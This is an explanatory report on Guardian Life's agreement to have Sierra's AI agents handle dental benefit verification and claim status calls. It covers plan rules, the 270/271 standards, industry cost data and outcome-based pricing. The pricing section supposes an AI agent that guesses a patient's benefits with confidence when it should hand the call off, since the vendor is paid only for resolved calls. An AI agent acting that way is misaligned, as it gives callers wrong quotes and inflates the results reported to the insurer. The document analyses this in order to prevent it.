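# Guardian's use of Sierra's AI agents for dental benefit calls

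## Dental benefits and the phone call that checks them

On November 5, 2026, the US insurer Guardian Life announced a multi-year agreement to use AI agents from the startup Sierra for about 1 million dental benefit verification calls a year. The agreement also covers payments and questions about claim status, according to *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents* (Dina, 2026). An AI agent is software built on language models that converses and also acts in a company's systems, for example by looking up a record. In a benefit verification call, the caller asks the insurer what a patient's dental plan will pay for, at what percentage and within what limits. The caller normally works at a dental office, though *AI agents are already calling insurers, warns Guardian Life tech chief* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that AI agents have begun to place calls to insurers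 too. Traditionally, a representative of the insurer looks up the answer and reads it out.

The office calls because it wants to tell the patient before treatment what they will owe. Under an American dental plan, that amount takes some work to calculate.

### How a dental plan limits what it pays

Medical insurance in the US normally limits how much a patient can owe in a year, whereas dental plans for adults usually limit how much the insurer will pay. Several smaller rules apply alongside that dental limit, and a mistake in applying any of them can make a treatment quote wrong.

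Some of the rules determine how much the plan and the patient each pay. A dentist who joins an insurer's network accepts the insurer's list of fees, and the listed fee for a treatment is its *allowed fee*. A dentist outside the network can charge more, and the patient usually owes the difference in addition to the costs below. The *deductible*, often around $50, is what the patient pays each year before the plan pays anything. After that, the plan pays a percentage that depends on the type of treatment, commonly 100% for cleanings and check-ups, 80% for fillings, and 50% for crowns, bridges and dentures. The *annual maximum*, commonly between $1,000 and $2,000, is the most the plan pays for one person in a year. A root canal and a crown can use up most of it.

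Other rules decide whether the plan pays at all. *Frequency limits* restrict how often it will pay for the same procedure. The Massachusetts Dental Society's *Reviewing Insurance Plans* gives examples including one cleaning every six months, fillings every two years, and crowns and full-mouth X-rays every five. During a *waiting period* after the patient joins, the plan will not pay for more extensive work such as bridges or dentures. Under a *missing-tooth clause*, it will not pay to replace a tooth the patient lost before coverage began.

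An office could learn the percentages and waiting periods once and keep them on file, but it has to keep asking the insurer for details about each patient: how much of the deductible the patient has paid, how much of the maximum is left, and when the patient last had a crown. These details change as claims come in, including claims from other dentists the office doesn't know about. The insurer has most of this history because it paid the claims, but it lacks the history of what a previous insurer paid for.

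The file would also have to be thick, since employers choose their own terms. In a benefits booklet for staff of the biotechnology company Exelixis, Guardian (2023) states that the employer funds the dental benefits directly and that Guardian does not insure them but only provides services such as handling claims. The same booklet has a section on a "benefit year maximum rollover", which lets a member carry some of an unused maximum into later years. Two colleagues on one plan can therefore have different amounts available even if neither has seen a dentist since January. For a plan that Guardian does insure, the member's certificate sets out the benefit options and how much Guardian will pay. The person or software answering the phone has to find the right employer's plan and then the right member's history.

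### A crown, worked through

Suppose a patient needs a crown. The allowed fee is $1,200, the patient still owes this year's $50 deductible, the plan pays 50% for crowns, and $400 of the annual maximum remains. The deductible comes off first, which leaves $1,150. Half of that is $575. Only $400 remains under the maximum, though, so the plan pays $400 and the patient pays the other $800. As a formula:

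plan's payment = the smaller of [percentage × (allowed fee − deductible still owed)] and [maximum remaining]

An office that had everything right except the maximum would have quoted the patient $625. The bill then comes in $175 higher than the quote. Small changes in the patient's circumstances move the result a good deal further:

| The patient's situation | Plan pays | Patient pays |
|---|---|---|
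| Plenty of the annual maximum left | $575 | $625 |
| $400 of the annual maximum left | $400 | $800 |
| Plan paid for a crown on the same tooth four years ago, and the limit is one in five years | $0 | $1,200 |
| Patient is still in the waiting period for crowns | $0 | $1,200 |
| Deductible already paid, plenty of the maximum left | $600 | $600 |

The annual maximum affects the quote for this crown only when less than $575 of it remains. If an office never checks the maximum, its quotes will mostly be right early in the benefit year, but it will start to misquote patients in the autumn. Overlooking a limit always makes the quote too low, by $175 or $575 in these cases, while overlooking that the patient has already paid the deductible makes it too high by only $25.

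A correct answer can be out of date by the time the patient is treated. If the insurer reports $400 remaining on Monday and then pays another dentist's claim on Wednesday, the patient who gets the crown on Friday owes more than $800. Dentrix Ascend, a vendor of software for dental practices, advises offices that cost certainty "is not about promising a perfect number", which seems right.

### Four questions that sound alike

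People in the trade use "verification" loosely, and it helps to separate what an office might be asking.

An *eligibility check* establishes whether the patient has coverage on a given date. A *benefit verification* also establishes what the plan pays for. Videa, which sells software for the task, makes the same distinction in its guide *Dental insurance verification*. It defines benefits as the payments by category or procedure, together with the frequency limits, waiting periods and maximums. For the crown, the answer to an eligibility check is "yes", while the answer to a benefit verification is "50% after a $50 deductible, $400 left this year, one crown per tooth every five years, no waiting period". The office needs the second answer to calculate the $800.

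For a *pre-treatment estimate*, the office submits its proposed treatment, often with X-rays, and the insurer calculates what it expects to pay. This takes longer than a benefit verification, and the amount is normally still an estimate because the patient's remaining maximum can shrink in the meantime. The insurer must also make judgments that a benefit verification doesn't require, such as whether a tooth needs a crown under the plan's rules. Dina's description of the Guardian agreement doesn't include pre-treatment estimates.

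A *claim status question* looks backward. The office has done the work and sent the bill, and it wants to know whether the insurer has received it, paid it, denied it or held it up. This is in one way an easier question to answer, because a claim has a definite status in the insurer's system and the answer requires no interpretation of plan rules. (Why the insurer denied a claim is another matter.)

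### Three ways to ask

An office can ask an insurer these questions by computer message, through the insurer's website, or by phone. Fax, email and post are slower alternatives to calling.

The computer message is called the *electronic eligibility transaction*. The office's practice software sends an inquiry in a standard format numbered 270, and the insurer's system replies in format 271, so nobody has to log in or talk to anyone. Both formats come from X12, a body that writes standards for business messages. A federal law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), requires automated eligibility checks to use them. Claim status checks use a separate pair, 276 and 277.

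Insurers' websites, or portals, show more. According to the Massachusetts Dental Society, all the major plans give registered offices online access to individual members' eligibility and benefit details. Guardian also has a portal and an app for members, who can use them to review plan details, look at processed dental claims and estimate the cost of care (Guardian, 2025). But a dental office deals with many insurers, and each has its own portal with its own login and layout.

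Dental offices still phone insurers largely because the electronic reply often lacks the detail that decides the patient's bill. Mark Moats, who chairs the American Dental Association's council on dental benefits, said in ADA News' *Benefit verification drives increased administrative spending in dental offices* that offices report they often don't get robust enough information through the automated transaction to rely on it, so they keep going to the portals. Henry Schein One, another software vendor, says that insurers return differing amounts of information, with some returning little of the plan's data, and that staff then call or open the portal for whatever is missing.

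The history of the rules for the 271 reply explains much of this. An insurer can describe benefits by *service type*, a broad category such as "restorative", or by *procedure code*, which identifies a specific treatment such as a porcelain crown. Medical and dental insurers built their replies around service types, which works tolerably when a plan treats everything in a category alike but badly when it has, say, a five-year rule for crowns and a two-year rule for fillings. In 2024 a task group at CAQH, an industry alliance that writes operating rules for these messages, was still assessing whether it was feasible to require benefit information by procedure code for dental care and other special cases, according to the group's charter in a CAQH slide deck (2024). The American Dental Association (ADA) has meanwhile written its own standard for the procedure-level data that a dental reply should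 contain, and a technical report on using the 270 and 271 messages in dental offices.

CAQH's rule-writing committee has filled in the gaps late and in stages. According to the version history in CAQH CORE's *Eligibility & Benefits (270/271) Data Content Rule vEB.2.1* (2025), the committee added requirements on maximum and remaining benefits, and on questions and replies by procedure code, in April 2022. It did not add requirements for specifying dental benefit limitations until June 2025. CAQH CORE's *CORE Eligibility & Benefits Data Content Rule* (2024), an earlier summary of the draft, lists better information for dental use cases as one of the update's two purposes, along with medication.

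Federal law is further behind. As of early 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operating rules for eligibility for a health plan transaction* still adopts the March 2011 version of the data content rule. Insurers may follow the newer versions, but federal law does not require them to. In the crown example, an insurer could probably comply with a reply that confirms the patient has coverage but omits the $400 remaining and the five-year limit, the two facts that most affected the patient's bill.

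In 2020 the ADA's House of Delegates directed the association to investigate a single system through which all insurers would give dentists accurate eligibility and benefit information. ADA News' *ADA continues search for unified solution to eligibility* included the complaint that verification is a daily problem and keeps staff on the phone.

If offices send the easy questions electronically and look up the moderately hard ones on a website, the questions that reach the phone will tend to be the awkward ones. This is an inference, and some offices surely phone out of habit or because they never registered for the portal. But anyone judging an AI agent on these calls should expect many of the million callers to ask something harder than whether a patient has insurance.

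### What the checking costs

The usual source for numbers is the CAQH Index, an annual survey of how medical and dental offices and insurers exchange administrative information. (CAQH became DataSpring in June 2026, so newer editions carry that name.) Each edition covers the previous year, so the table gives both years. The figures come from the 2025 edition (CAQH, 2025). "Fully electronic" refers to checks that use the 270 and 271 messages.

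| Edition | Year of the data | Dental administrative spending | Possible savings | Eligibility and benefit checks that were fully electronic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2022 | $6.3 billion | $1.9 billion | 79% |
| 2024 | 2023 | $6.9 billion | $2.1 billion | 82% |
| 2025 | 2024 | $6.6 billion | $1.9 billion | 80% |

ADA News' *DataSpring, powered by CAQH, seeks dental providers for 2026 index* (2026) puts the latest spending total at $6.6 billion for 5.2 billion transactions of all kinds, from checking coverage to receiving payment. Verification is the largest part, at about 30% of spending in the 2023 data. Spending on it rose 45% in 2022, according to the 2023 edition by CAQH (2024), and another 15% in 2023, to $2.1 billion, according to ADA News. These increases imply spending of roughly $1.3 billion in 2021.

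CAQH gives different reasons for the two rises. In 2022, the time dental offices spent per transaction rose by an average of 22% across all transaction types, which accounted for 95% of the growth in total dental spending. CAQH attributed this to staff shortages and to new hires who needed longer to learn the work. It attributed the 2023 rise in part to portals, whose varying formats and requirements made each check more expensive. The electronic share dipped in 2024 because some offices went back to portals and manual work after a ransomware attack that February on Change Healthcare, a company that relays messages between offices and insurers.

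Two things help explain how a single insurer can take a million verification calls a year when the electronic share is 80%. First, Videa cites a CAQH estimate of 1.2 billion dental eligibility and benefit verifications in 2023, so Guardian's million calls would be roughly one in 1,200. Second, the Index puts eligibility checks and benefit verifications in one category and calculates the electronic share from the volumes that insurers report. An office that sends a 270 message, gets back little more than "active", and then phones for the rest has made one electronic check and one manual one. The electronic share counts the electronic check whether or not the reply was useful.

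The cost of one check by phone, website or electronic message is harder to pin down than the national totals suggest. The numbers come from a survey form that dental offices fill out for CAQH (2024). For each type of transaction, an office enters its average monthly volume and the average time one transaction takes, in minutes and seconds, with separate entries for fully electronic, partially electronic and manual modes. CAQH asks offices to consult their records, or to give their best estimate if they have none. Participants get $100 and a report comparing them with national benchmarks. CAQH then converts the time into money using labor costs (wages, benefits and related overhead), but excludes what the office pays for software.

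Several features of the form limit what the results show. Offices leave out the time they spend gathering information beforehand and following up afterward, so the survey understates the time taken by a call that leads to a second call. The timing instructions do not mention time on hold, so each office has to decide whether waiting counts as conducting the transaction. The manual mode combines phone with fax, email and paper, so the survey cannot yield a figure for phone calls alone. The "partially electronic" mode combines portals with interactive voice response, the recorded menus that callers navigate by keypad or voice.

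The public edition of the 2025 Index does not break down dental cost or time by mode. Slides from April 2026 place the transaction-level cost and time data in Index Pro, a gated product (CAQH, 2026). The public totals for 2023, $2.1 billion for 1.2 billion checks, give a rough average of $1.75 per check across all modes, including labor at both dental offices and insurers. Most checks were electronic and cheap, so a phone check must cost much more than that. CAQH does publish costs by mode for medical offices, with all transaction types combined, of about $8 for a manual transaction and about $3 for an electronic one. Henry Schein One reports that filling in missing benefit data by phone or portal can take up to 20 minutes per verification. That figure is an upper bound from an internal survey of 23 customers by a company with a product to sell, so it deserves little weight as an average.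 At an assumed labor cost of $30 an hour, a 20-minute call would cost the office $10, not counting the insurance representative's time.

The $1.9 billion, and the $580 million for verification alone in the 2023 data, are what the industry could save by moving the remaining portal and manual work to standard electronic transactions. They do not estimate the gain from having an AI agent answer the phone. An AI agent saves the insurer's representative time, but someone at the dental office still has to stay on the line for the conversation, even if the wait beforehand disappears. Dental offices accounted for 81% of the possible dental savings in the 2022 data.

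A call with an AI agent also doesn't fit clearly into the survey's categories. CAQH's form classifies a phone call as manual and an interactive voice response system as partially electronic, and an AI agent on a phone line is arguably both. If offices start reporting these calls as partially electronic, the reported share of manual verifications will fall even though staff are still making the same phone calls.

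## What Guardian and Sierra agreed and how Sierra charges

Guardian Life's *Guardian press releases*, the company's list of announcements, describes the agreement with Sierra as a "multi-year, strategic partnership" but doesn't give the number of years. Guardian's July contract with the technology company HCLTech, by contrast, runs for seven years, according to Morgan Lewis (2026), the law firm that advised Guardian on it. Dina reports that Guardian has shared no targets or financial terms for its work with Sierra, so the public doesn't know how many calls the AI agents should finish, how often their answers have to be right, or what Guardian pays for them.

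Guardian has given no call volume for payments or claim status questions, and it isn't clear what "payments" covers. It could mean taking premiums by phone from members and employers. This is technically possible, since Stanciuc (2026), in *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents*, reports that Sierra's AI agents can now take card payments through the payment company Stripe. It could also mean telling a dental office when the payment for a claim went out, which fits better with claim status. The difference matters because an AI agent that takes money can do more damage than one that reads out a date.

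Executives at the two companies gave different reasons for the deal. Bret Taylor, Sierra's chief executive, said nobody should have to wait on hold to check a claim or confirm dental benefits. Michael Prestileo, Guardian's chief strategy officer, said staff could concentrate on cases where "human judgment and connection matter most". Neither executive mentions accuracy or cost in the remarks Dina quotes.

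Taylor's reason is easier to accept. Software can answer hundreds of calls at once, so the queue should mostly disappear, though callers may still have to wait if the AI agent passes them to a representative (a *handoff*). Prestileo's reason depends on sorting the calls well. If the record is right, finding that a patient has $400 left of an annual maximum takes no judgment, but working out whether a five-year limit on crowns applies when a previous insurer paid for the last crown takes some. An office might open both calls with the same request.

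### Reading the figure of 1 million

Guardian's statement most naturally means that Sierra's AI agents will pick up about a million calls a year, or roughly 4,000 every working day. It would be accurate whether the agents finished 70% of those calls alone, leaving 300,000 a year for representatives, or only half, leaving 500,000.

Guardian also has not said how many calls it receives in total, or how many concern dental benefits. Dina describes the work as some of Guardian's busiest customer service, which would be true whether the million calls were all of Guardian's benefit verification calls or only a large share of them.

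The announcement, as Dina reports it, doesn't identify the callers either. Santa Clara University's *Guardian Employee Benefits Hotline*, an undated guide for the university's staff, describes a recorded voice that asks callers whether they are an employee, a healthcare provider, an employer or a broker, and then whether the call is about dental. So Guardian takes dental calls from members as well as dental offices, and could presumably count them separately. Most of the million calls probably come from offices, but a member might ask much the same questions, such as whether the plan covers a crown.

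What a call covers depends on who is calling. A member usually asks about one family, while a dental office with a full schedule may ask about several patients in one call. If the AI agent gets four patients right and one wrong, someone has to decide whether to count that as one successful call, one failure, or five separate questions.

How much Sierra's AI agents improve on the previous arrangement is also uncertain, because Guardian already had some automation. In Digital Insurance's *Creating an omnichannel at Guardian*, an interview from after the release of ChatGPT, Guardian's Dean Del Vecchio described a system that could support claim requests and benefit eligibility questions by chat or voice. Some callers with easy questions may therefore have stopped reaching representatives years ago. If so, Sierra's agents will partly replace older software, and the gain will be smaller than a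 comparison with a fully staffed phone line would suggest.

It is also unclear whether the service was live on November 5, because Guardian announced it as something it will do. By November 23, Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026) listed Guardian as a customer, but companies name customers from the day they sign. Sierra says its AI agents can go live within weeks, and its co-founder Clay Bavor said the health insurer Cigna went from a first conversation to a live service in 56 days. Guardian could have been running a trial since the summer, or it could start in 2027 and take a year to build up to a million calls.

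### The two companies

Guardian is a mutual insurance company, which means its policyholders own it. It dates from 1860 and had over 9,000 employees around 2020, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Virtudent And Guardian Life Announce Teledentistry Partnership*. It is based in New York City and sells life, disability and dental insurance and other employee benefits. Guardian Life (2026) reports that it had $86.8 billion in admitted assets at the end of 2024. Admitted assets are those that regulators let an insurer count toward its ability to pay claims.

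As a mutual insurer, Guardian can return surplus money to policyholders as dividends. Guardian Life's *Guardian announces strategic partnership with Avantos* puts the 2026 dividend allocation at $1.7 billion, the largest in the company's history. Guardian considers its expenses when it sets the dividend, so cheaper phone calls could raise it, but any plausible saving on a million calls would be less than one percent of the 2026 allocation.

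Sierra is one of several AI companies Guardian has made deals with. Dina counts the Sierra agreement as the third such deal in a year, after a deal with HCLTech and an investment in Avantos, which makes an AI platform for financial advisers. Guardian also has an agreement with SuperDial, whose AI agents phone dentists to check Guardian's information about them.

Taylor and Bavor founded Sierra, which launched in February 2024. Taylor was previously co-chief executive of Salesforce, the business software company, and chairs the board of OpenAI. Earlier, according to Sierra's *Bret Taylor*, he co-created Google Maps and was Facebook's chief technology officer. Bavor was an executive at Google. Sierra builds AI agents that answer calls and messages for large businesses, and it claims 46% of the Fortune 50, the fifty largest US companies by revenue, as customers. The agents' healthcare uses include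 revenue cycle management, the work of getting bills paid, which Sierra describes as running between providers and payers, so the company has an interest in both sides of the calls between them.

Sierra (2025) reports that the company took seven quarters to reach $100 million in annual recurring revenue. It passed $400 million about a year later. On November 23, 2026, Sierra announced that it was raising $1.75 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, nearly double the $15.8 billion that Stanciuc gives for May.

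Annual recurring revenue normally means the yearly value of a company's subscriptions. For a company that charges by results, the figure depends partly on a guess about how many results its software will produce, and Sierra doesn't explain in the funding post how it makes that guess. If the figure is right, investors are paying about 75 times Sierra's yearly revenue, which only makes sense if Sierra wins much more work like Guardian's.

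### Paying by result

Guardian hasn't disclosed even the unit it pays by, but Sierra's general method is public, because Sierra has made a selling point of it.

Most business software is priced per user, or "seat". An insurer pays for a year's license for each representative, however many calls come in. Other vendors charge for consumption, by the minute, the conversation or the amount of computing. At a per-minute rate, an eight-minute call costs twice as much as a four-minute call, whether or not it helped anyone. *Outcome-based pricing* means charging for each agreed result, such as a resolved question. If the conversation doesn't resolve anything, there is usually no charge, according to Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* (December 2024).

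Bavor put it more strictly in an interview at the HLTH healthcare conference in Las Vegas on November 17, 2026. He gave examples of results that Sierra can bill for, including booked appointments and resolved claims or benefits questions, and said, "If and only if that happens, is there a charge". Health Data Management's *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings* (2026) reported the remark. Guardian's callers ask benefits questions, so this is the best public clue to how Guardian's contract might work.

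This is still only a clue, because "in most cases" is weaker than "if and only if" and Sierra's written accounts allow more exceptions than Bavor did. Sierra's 2024 essay suggests charging per conversation, regardless of the result, for calls in which the AI agent mainly greets people and routes them. *Outcomemaxxing* (2026), Sierra's update eighteen months later, says the company isn't dogmatic and charges by consumption where that suits the problem. Guardian's calls could well combine the two, with one price for identifying the caller and another for answering the question.

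Charging by result remains unusual. *AI Pricing*, by the consulting firm Bain, divides AI pricing into charges for effort (such as computing used), output (work delivered) and outcome (a business result). Among software companies that have introduced these charges, Bain finds that about 35% charge for effort, 55% for output and 10% for outcome. Bain thinks customer support is the one category where outcome pricing has become established, because both sides can observe a resolved conversation and attribute it to the software. It names Sierra as an example. But Bain says that even in customer support, many vendors find these contracts slow to negotiate and hard to bill.

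Bain distinguishes output from outcome pricing by asking who carries the risk of poor quality. Under output pricing the customer does, because the vendor is paid whether or not the work is useful. If Guardian pays for every call in which the AI agent reads out a patient's remaining maximum, including calls in which the figure is wrong, then by this test it is paying for output, even if the contract calls the charge outcome-based.

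Bain also finds that about four in five vendors introducing AI pricing sell capacity, meaning the customer commits to a fixed amount and gets no refund for what it doesn't use. The round figure of a million calls a year over several years could be such a commitment, or just Guardian's estimate of its own traffic. If it is a commitment, Guardian would owe the money even if the AI agents resolved fewer calls than it had planned for, which would weaken the promise of paying only for results.

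### Contained, resolved and correct

Bavor's rule can be applied only once the two sides agree on what has to happen. A *contained call* ends without reaching a representative, whether or not the caller got what they needed. A *resolved call* meets the caller's need, according to the contract's test. A call can be contained or resolved without the caller getting a *correct answer*, which is one that matches the patient's plan and record at the time of the call.

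A phone system can detect containment by itself, which is one reason it makes a tempting measure. To judge resolution, someone needs evidence about what the caller wanted. To judge correctness, someone has to compare the answer with Guardian's records. The three come apart in quite ordinary calls:

| What happens | Contained? | Need met? | Answer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI agent reports that $400 of the maximum remains, which is true | Yes | Yes | Yes |
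| The AI agent reports a full maximum when only $400 remains, and the office thanks it and hangs up | Yes | No, but the office thinks so | No |
| The AI agent reports that a claim is pending, but the office needed to know which document is missing | Yes | No | Yes |
| The caller loses patience and hangs up | Yes | No | No answer |
| The AI agent hands the call to a representative, who gives the right figure | No | Yes | Yes |

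The false report of a full maximum is the hardest of these for any pricing scheme to handle, because the call seems to have gone well. The office quotes the patient $625 for the crown. The $175 shortfall appears only when Guardian processes the claim, perhaps weeks later, and by then Guardian may have paid Sierra for a resolved call.

Health Data Management used the pending claim as its own example, and it makes a good test of a contract. Suppose a dental office sent Guardian a claim for a crown three weeks ago, and Guardian is waiting for an X-ray. The office calls, the AI agent finds the claim and truthfully reports that it is pending, and the call ends. Whether Sierra has earned its fee depends on the definition. Here are some that a contract might use:

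- *The call ended without a handoff.* Sierra earns the fee. It would also earn it if the caller had given up in frustration.
- *The caller agreed that the answer had helped.* Sierra probably earns the fee, since an office that has no idea a document is missing has no reason to complain.
- *The office did not call again about the claim within seven days.* Sierra earns the fee if the office waits ten days, which is a natural thing to do with a claim that is merely pending.
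- *The AI agent gave the status, the reason for it and what the office should do next.* Sierra earns nothing.
- *Guardian finished processing the claim.* Sierra earns nothing yet. It would also earn nothing if the AI agent had asked for the X-ray and the office had forgotten to send it.

The definition that waits for Guardian to process the claim is probably the least workable, though it looks the most demanding. Sierra argues in *Outcomemaxxing* that its pricing suits only results that both sides can clearly attribute to the software, and that anything else leads to endless debate. Whether a claim is paid depends on the office, Guardian's reviewers and the plan, as well as the AI agent. Requiring the status, the reason and the next step avoids that debate, because an auditor can check all three from the recording and the claim record.

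For benefit verification, the equivalent would be a list of facts that the AI agent has to get right for the procedure: the percentage covered, the deductible still owed, the maximum remaining, and any waiting period or frequency limit. A contract that required only "benefits information" would let Sierra charge for a call that left out the limit on crowns. An office might not notice the omission, particularly if a new employee made the call.

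Health Data Management also suggests that the result Sierra charges for could be a referral to a person who can act on the case. Sierra usually charges nothing when the AI agent has to pass a case on, and this difference matters a good deal for how the agent should behave.

### Whom the pricing favors

Sierra argues that outcome-based pricing gives the vendor a reason to finish the job. A vendor that charges by the seat earns more when its customer has more people answering phones, even if its product is supposed to reduce that number. Charging by usage rewards the vendor when its AI agent talks for longer than necessary. Under outcome-based pricing, when Sierra's AI agent fails on a call, Sierra has still spent money on running it but can't bill the customer. Salesforce Ben, a trade publication, points out that this moves much of the risk from the customer to the vendor. Sierra's argument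 seems right, and outcome-based pricing is a real improvement on paying by the minute.

But Sierra's incentive is only for calls to meet the definition of a result. A loose definition raises its revenue without any improvement in the AI agent. If a call leaves the office confused and the office calls back, Sierra could earn two fees for the same question, because both calls could count as resolved.

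Free handoffs can give Sierra a financial incentive for its AI agent to guess. Suppose the agent finds two plan records for the same patient and can't tell which applies. It should pass the call to a representative, but Sierra earns nothing if it does and may earn a fee if the agent picks one record and reads it out with confidence. Engineers who adjust the agent to raise the number of billable calls could unintentionally make it guess. Guardian's own incentives don't fully correct for this, because Guardian also saves money whenever its representatives don't have to take a call, and a wrong quote first affects the dental office and the patient, who have no say in the contract.

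Defenders of outcome pricing can argue that a contract can define the result precisely and let the customer check it. Sierra says it agrees on the criteria for each outcome in advance. Zendesk, a competitor, has announced that it will charge only for resolutions it has verified, according to TechRadar's *Zendesk links AI pricing to verified resolution outcomes*. Enterprise DNA describes the verification as a check by both the AI agent and a separate evaluator. That is better than letting the AI agent alone check its own work, but if Zendesk runs both, the seller still decides when the buyer owes money. Futurum's *Zendesk Bets on Autonomous AI Agents & Outcome Pricing* warns that a vendor using this pricing could lose trust as well as revenue if it can't show results that customers can audit.

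Guardian is better placed than most buyers to audit an AI agent's work, because an insurer can take a sample of recorded calls and compare each figure the agent gave with the member's record at that moment. This is tedious, but it does not require guessing whether the caller was satisfied, as a shop must when it checks whether an agent resolved a complaint.

The audit also needs a penalty behind it, and the penalty has to be surprisingly large. Take an invented fee of $1.50 for a resolved call, with nothing for a handoff, and suppose that the AI agent's answer has a probability *q* of being right. If Sierra merely loses the fee for a wrong answer, answering earns it $1.50 × *q* on average. That is always more than the zero it gets for a handoff, so Sierra does best if its AI agent always guesses. If Sierra also pays a penalty *P* for each wrong answer, then answering is worth more than a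 handoff only when

$1.50 × *q* > *P* × (1 − *q*)

If Guardian catches every error, the penalty *P* has to be $28.50, or 19 times the fee, to make a handoff the better choice for Sierra whenever the AI agent is less than 95% likely to be right. If Guardian audits one call in ten, the penalty for each error it finds has to be close to $300.

Vendors would presumably resist paying $300 over a $1.50 call, but paying them for good handoffs would lower the penalty needed. If Sierra earned $1.00 for correctly passing on a call it couldn't answer, the penalty under a full audit would drop from $28.50 to $8.50. Guardian would then be paying for calls that its representatives still had to finish, and it would have to watch for an AI agent that passed on too many. These figures leave out what each call costs Sierra to run. Whether Guardian's contract includes penalties, paid handoffs or audits is not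 public.

Guardian can decline to renew if the service disappoints. In *Outcomemaxxing*, Sierra argues that a vendor charging by results loses customers and profit when it fails to deliver. A multi-year term somewhat reduces Sierra's risk of losing Guardian as a customer, depending on how easily Guardian can leave early.

### What the calls might cost

Without a published price, only an example with invented numbers is possible. Suppose that Guardian receives 1 million calls a year, that a call costs $6 when a representative handles it, and that Sierra charges $1.50 for each call its AI agents resolve. If representatives answer everything, Guardian spends $6 million. If the AI agents resolve 70% of the calls, Guardian pays Sierra $1.05 million for 700,000 calls and spends $1.8 million on representatives for the other 300,000. The total is $2.85 million, a saving of $3.15 million. In general:

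total cost = calls × [share resolved × Sierra's fee + (1 − share resolved) × cost per representative's call]

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Invented case | Paid to Sierra | Spent on representatives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives answer every call | $0 | $6.00 million | $6.00 million |
| AI agents resolve 70% | $1.05 million | $1.80 million | $2.85 million |
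| AI agents resolve 50% | $0.75 million | $3.00 million | $3.75 million |
| AI agents resolve 90% | $1.35 million | $0.60 million | $1.95 million |
| AI agents resolve 70%, but Sierra charges $1.50 for every call | $1.50 million | $1.80 million | $3.30 million |
| AI agents resolve 70%, and each remaining call costs $9 | $1.05 million | $2.70 million | $3.75 million |
| Sierra bills for 70%, but 100,000 of those callers ring back and reach a representative | $1.05 million | $2.40 million | $3.45 million |

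Even when the AI agents resolve 70% of calls, representatives account for nearly two-thirds of the spending. Each additional percentage point resolved saves Guardian $45,000, so a buyer might care more about the resolution rate than about the fee, and should worry about how the vendor measures that rate. If Sierra charged for every call instead of every resolved call, Guardian would pay an additional $450,000 for the 300,000 calls that the AI agents failed to finish.

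The case with $9 calls is probably more realistic than the basic one. If the AI agents resolve the quick questions, the remaining calls will be the long ones. The average across all million calls could still have been $6 beforehand, with easy calls costing a little under $5 and hard ones $9. Guardian would then save $2.25 million rather than $3.15 million, because the calls it automated were the cheaper ones.

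The invented prices are plausible. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates in *Sierra uses support volume as moat* that AI support agents cost around $0.99 to $1.50 per resolution, compared with $10 to $15 when a person handles the request. It also estimates that the newest agents can resolve 60% to 80% of conversations. These estimates cover customer support in general, where many requests are simpler than a question about crowns. If a representative's call cost $10, the basic example would cost $4.05 million against $10 million.

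The example leaves out the cost of setting up the service and of paying people to check the calls. It also assumes that spending on representatives falls as soon as they take fewer calls. If Guardian moves them to the harder cases that Prestileo described, it will have more staff time for those cases but save less money.

These are small sums for both companies. A fee of $1.05 million would be about 0.25% of Sierra's annual recurring revenue. Sierra might value Guardian less for the fee than as a customer it can cite to other insurers, which would give it a reason to do the work well and to report a high resolution rate.

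The 100,000 callers who ring back are in the same position as the office with the pending claim. Guardian pays Sierra $150,000 for their first calls, then spends $600,000 on having representatives answer their second calls. Sierra's invoice would list 70% of calls as resolved, although the AI agents had met the needs of only 60% of the original callers. To find the difference, Guardian would have to link each repeat call to the patient or claim it concerned. It could recover the first fee only if its contract allowed it.

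## How an AI agent answers a benefits call

Guardian has not described how it set up its AI agents. The best evidence on how a call works comes from Sierra's technical posts about its own product and from researchers who have tested similar systems. In these systems, a language model usually runs the conversation, while ordinary code checks identities and fetches records. Most of the ways a call can fail depend on how the builders divide the work between the model and the code.

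### A call about a crown

In this invented call, a dental office asks about the patient from the earlier example, who needs a $1,200 crown and has $400 left of the annual maximum.

| The caller | What the software does | The AI agent's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The phone rings | The phone system connects the call and plays a stored greeting | "Dental benefits, this is an automated assistant. How can I help?" |
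| "Hi, it's Dana at Elm Street Dental. I need benefits for a patient." | The language model classifies the call as a benefit verification from a dental office | "Please enter the office's tax ID on your keypad." |
| Enters nine digits | Code finds an exact match in the insurer's list of offices | "Thanks. What are the patient's member number and date of birth?" |
| Reads out both | Code finds one member who matches both, and only then lets the model use the benefits lookup | "I have the patient's plan. Which treatment, and when?" |
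| "Porcelain crown on number thirty, next Thursday." | The model fills in a request with the procedure, the tooth and the date. A rule in the code requires the caller to confirm any tooth number | "That's tooth three-zero, the lower right first molar?" |
| "Yes." | Code sends the request to the benefits system, which returns the percentage, the deductible, the remaining maximum and the plan's limits on crowns | "The plan pays 50% after the deductible. The patient still owes $50 of that, and has $400 left of this year's maximum." |
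| "Four hundred, okay. Any limits?" | Code compares the caller's figure with the record. The model takes the limits from the same lookup | "Yes, $400. One crown per tooth every five years, and no waiting period. We have no earlier crown on that tooth." |
| "She had one there three years ago, under her old insurance. Does that count?" | The record holds only this insurer's claims. A rule sends questions about other insurers' claims to a representative | "I can't settle that from our records, so I'll pass you to a representative. Shall I fax you what we have so far?" |
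| "Please." | Code faxes the figures to the number on file, waits for the fax system to accept them, and transfers the call with a summary | "The fax is on its way. Connecting you now." |

The handoff is correct, even though a guess would have ended the call sooner, because the answer decides whether the plan pays anything. The patient owes $800 if the old crown doesn't count toward the five-year limit and $1,200 if it does.

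The summary sent with a transferred call matters almost as much as the decision to transfer it. *What is voice AI?*, Sierra's guide for buyers, recommends giving the representative the caller's identity and purpose, the information collected so far, any actions attempted and their results, and the reason for the handoff. Without that summary, Dana has to start again from the tax ID. Under its usual pricing, Sierra might earn nothing from this call, even though the AI agent had already given the office five correct facts about the plan.

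### From sound to an exact match

Before the software can use a sentence, it has to detect that the caller has finished it. This is hard on a benefits line because people pause between groups of digits when they read out a member number. Software that treats a pause as the end will interrupt them partway through. Sierra says in *Engineering low-latency voice agents* that it trained its own model to detect the end of speech, and that this cut the delay by hundreds of milliseconds compared with off-the-shelf tools.

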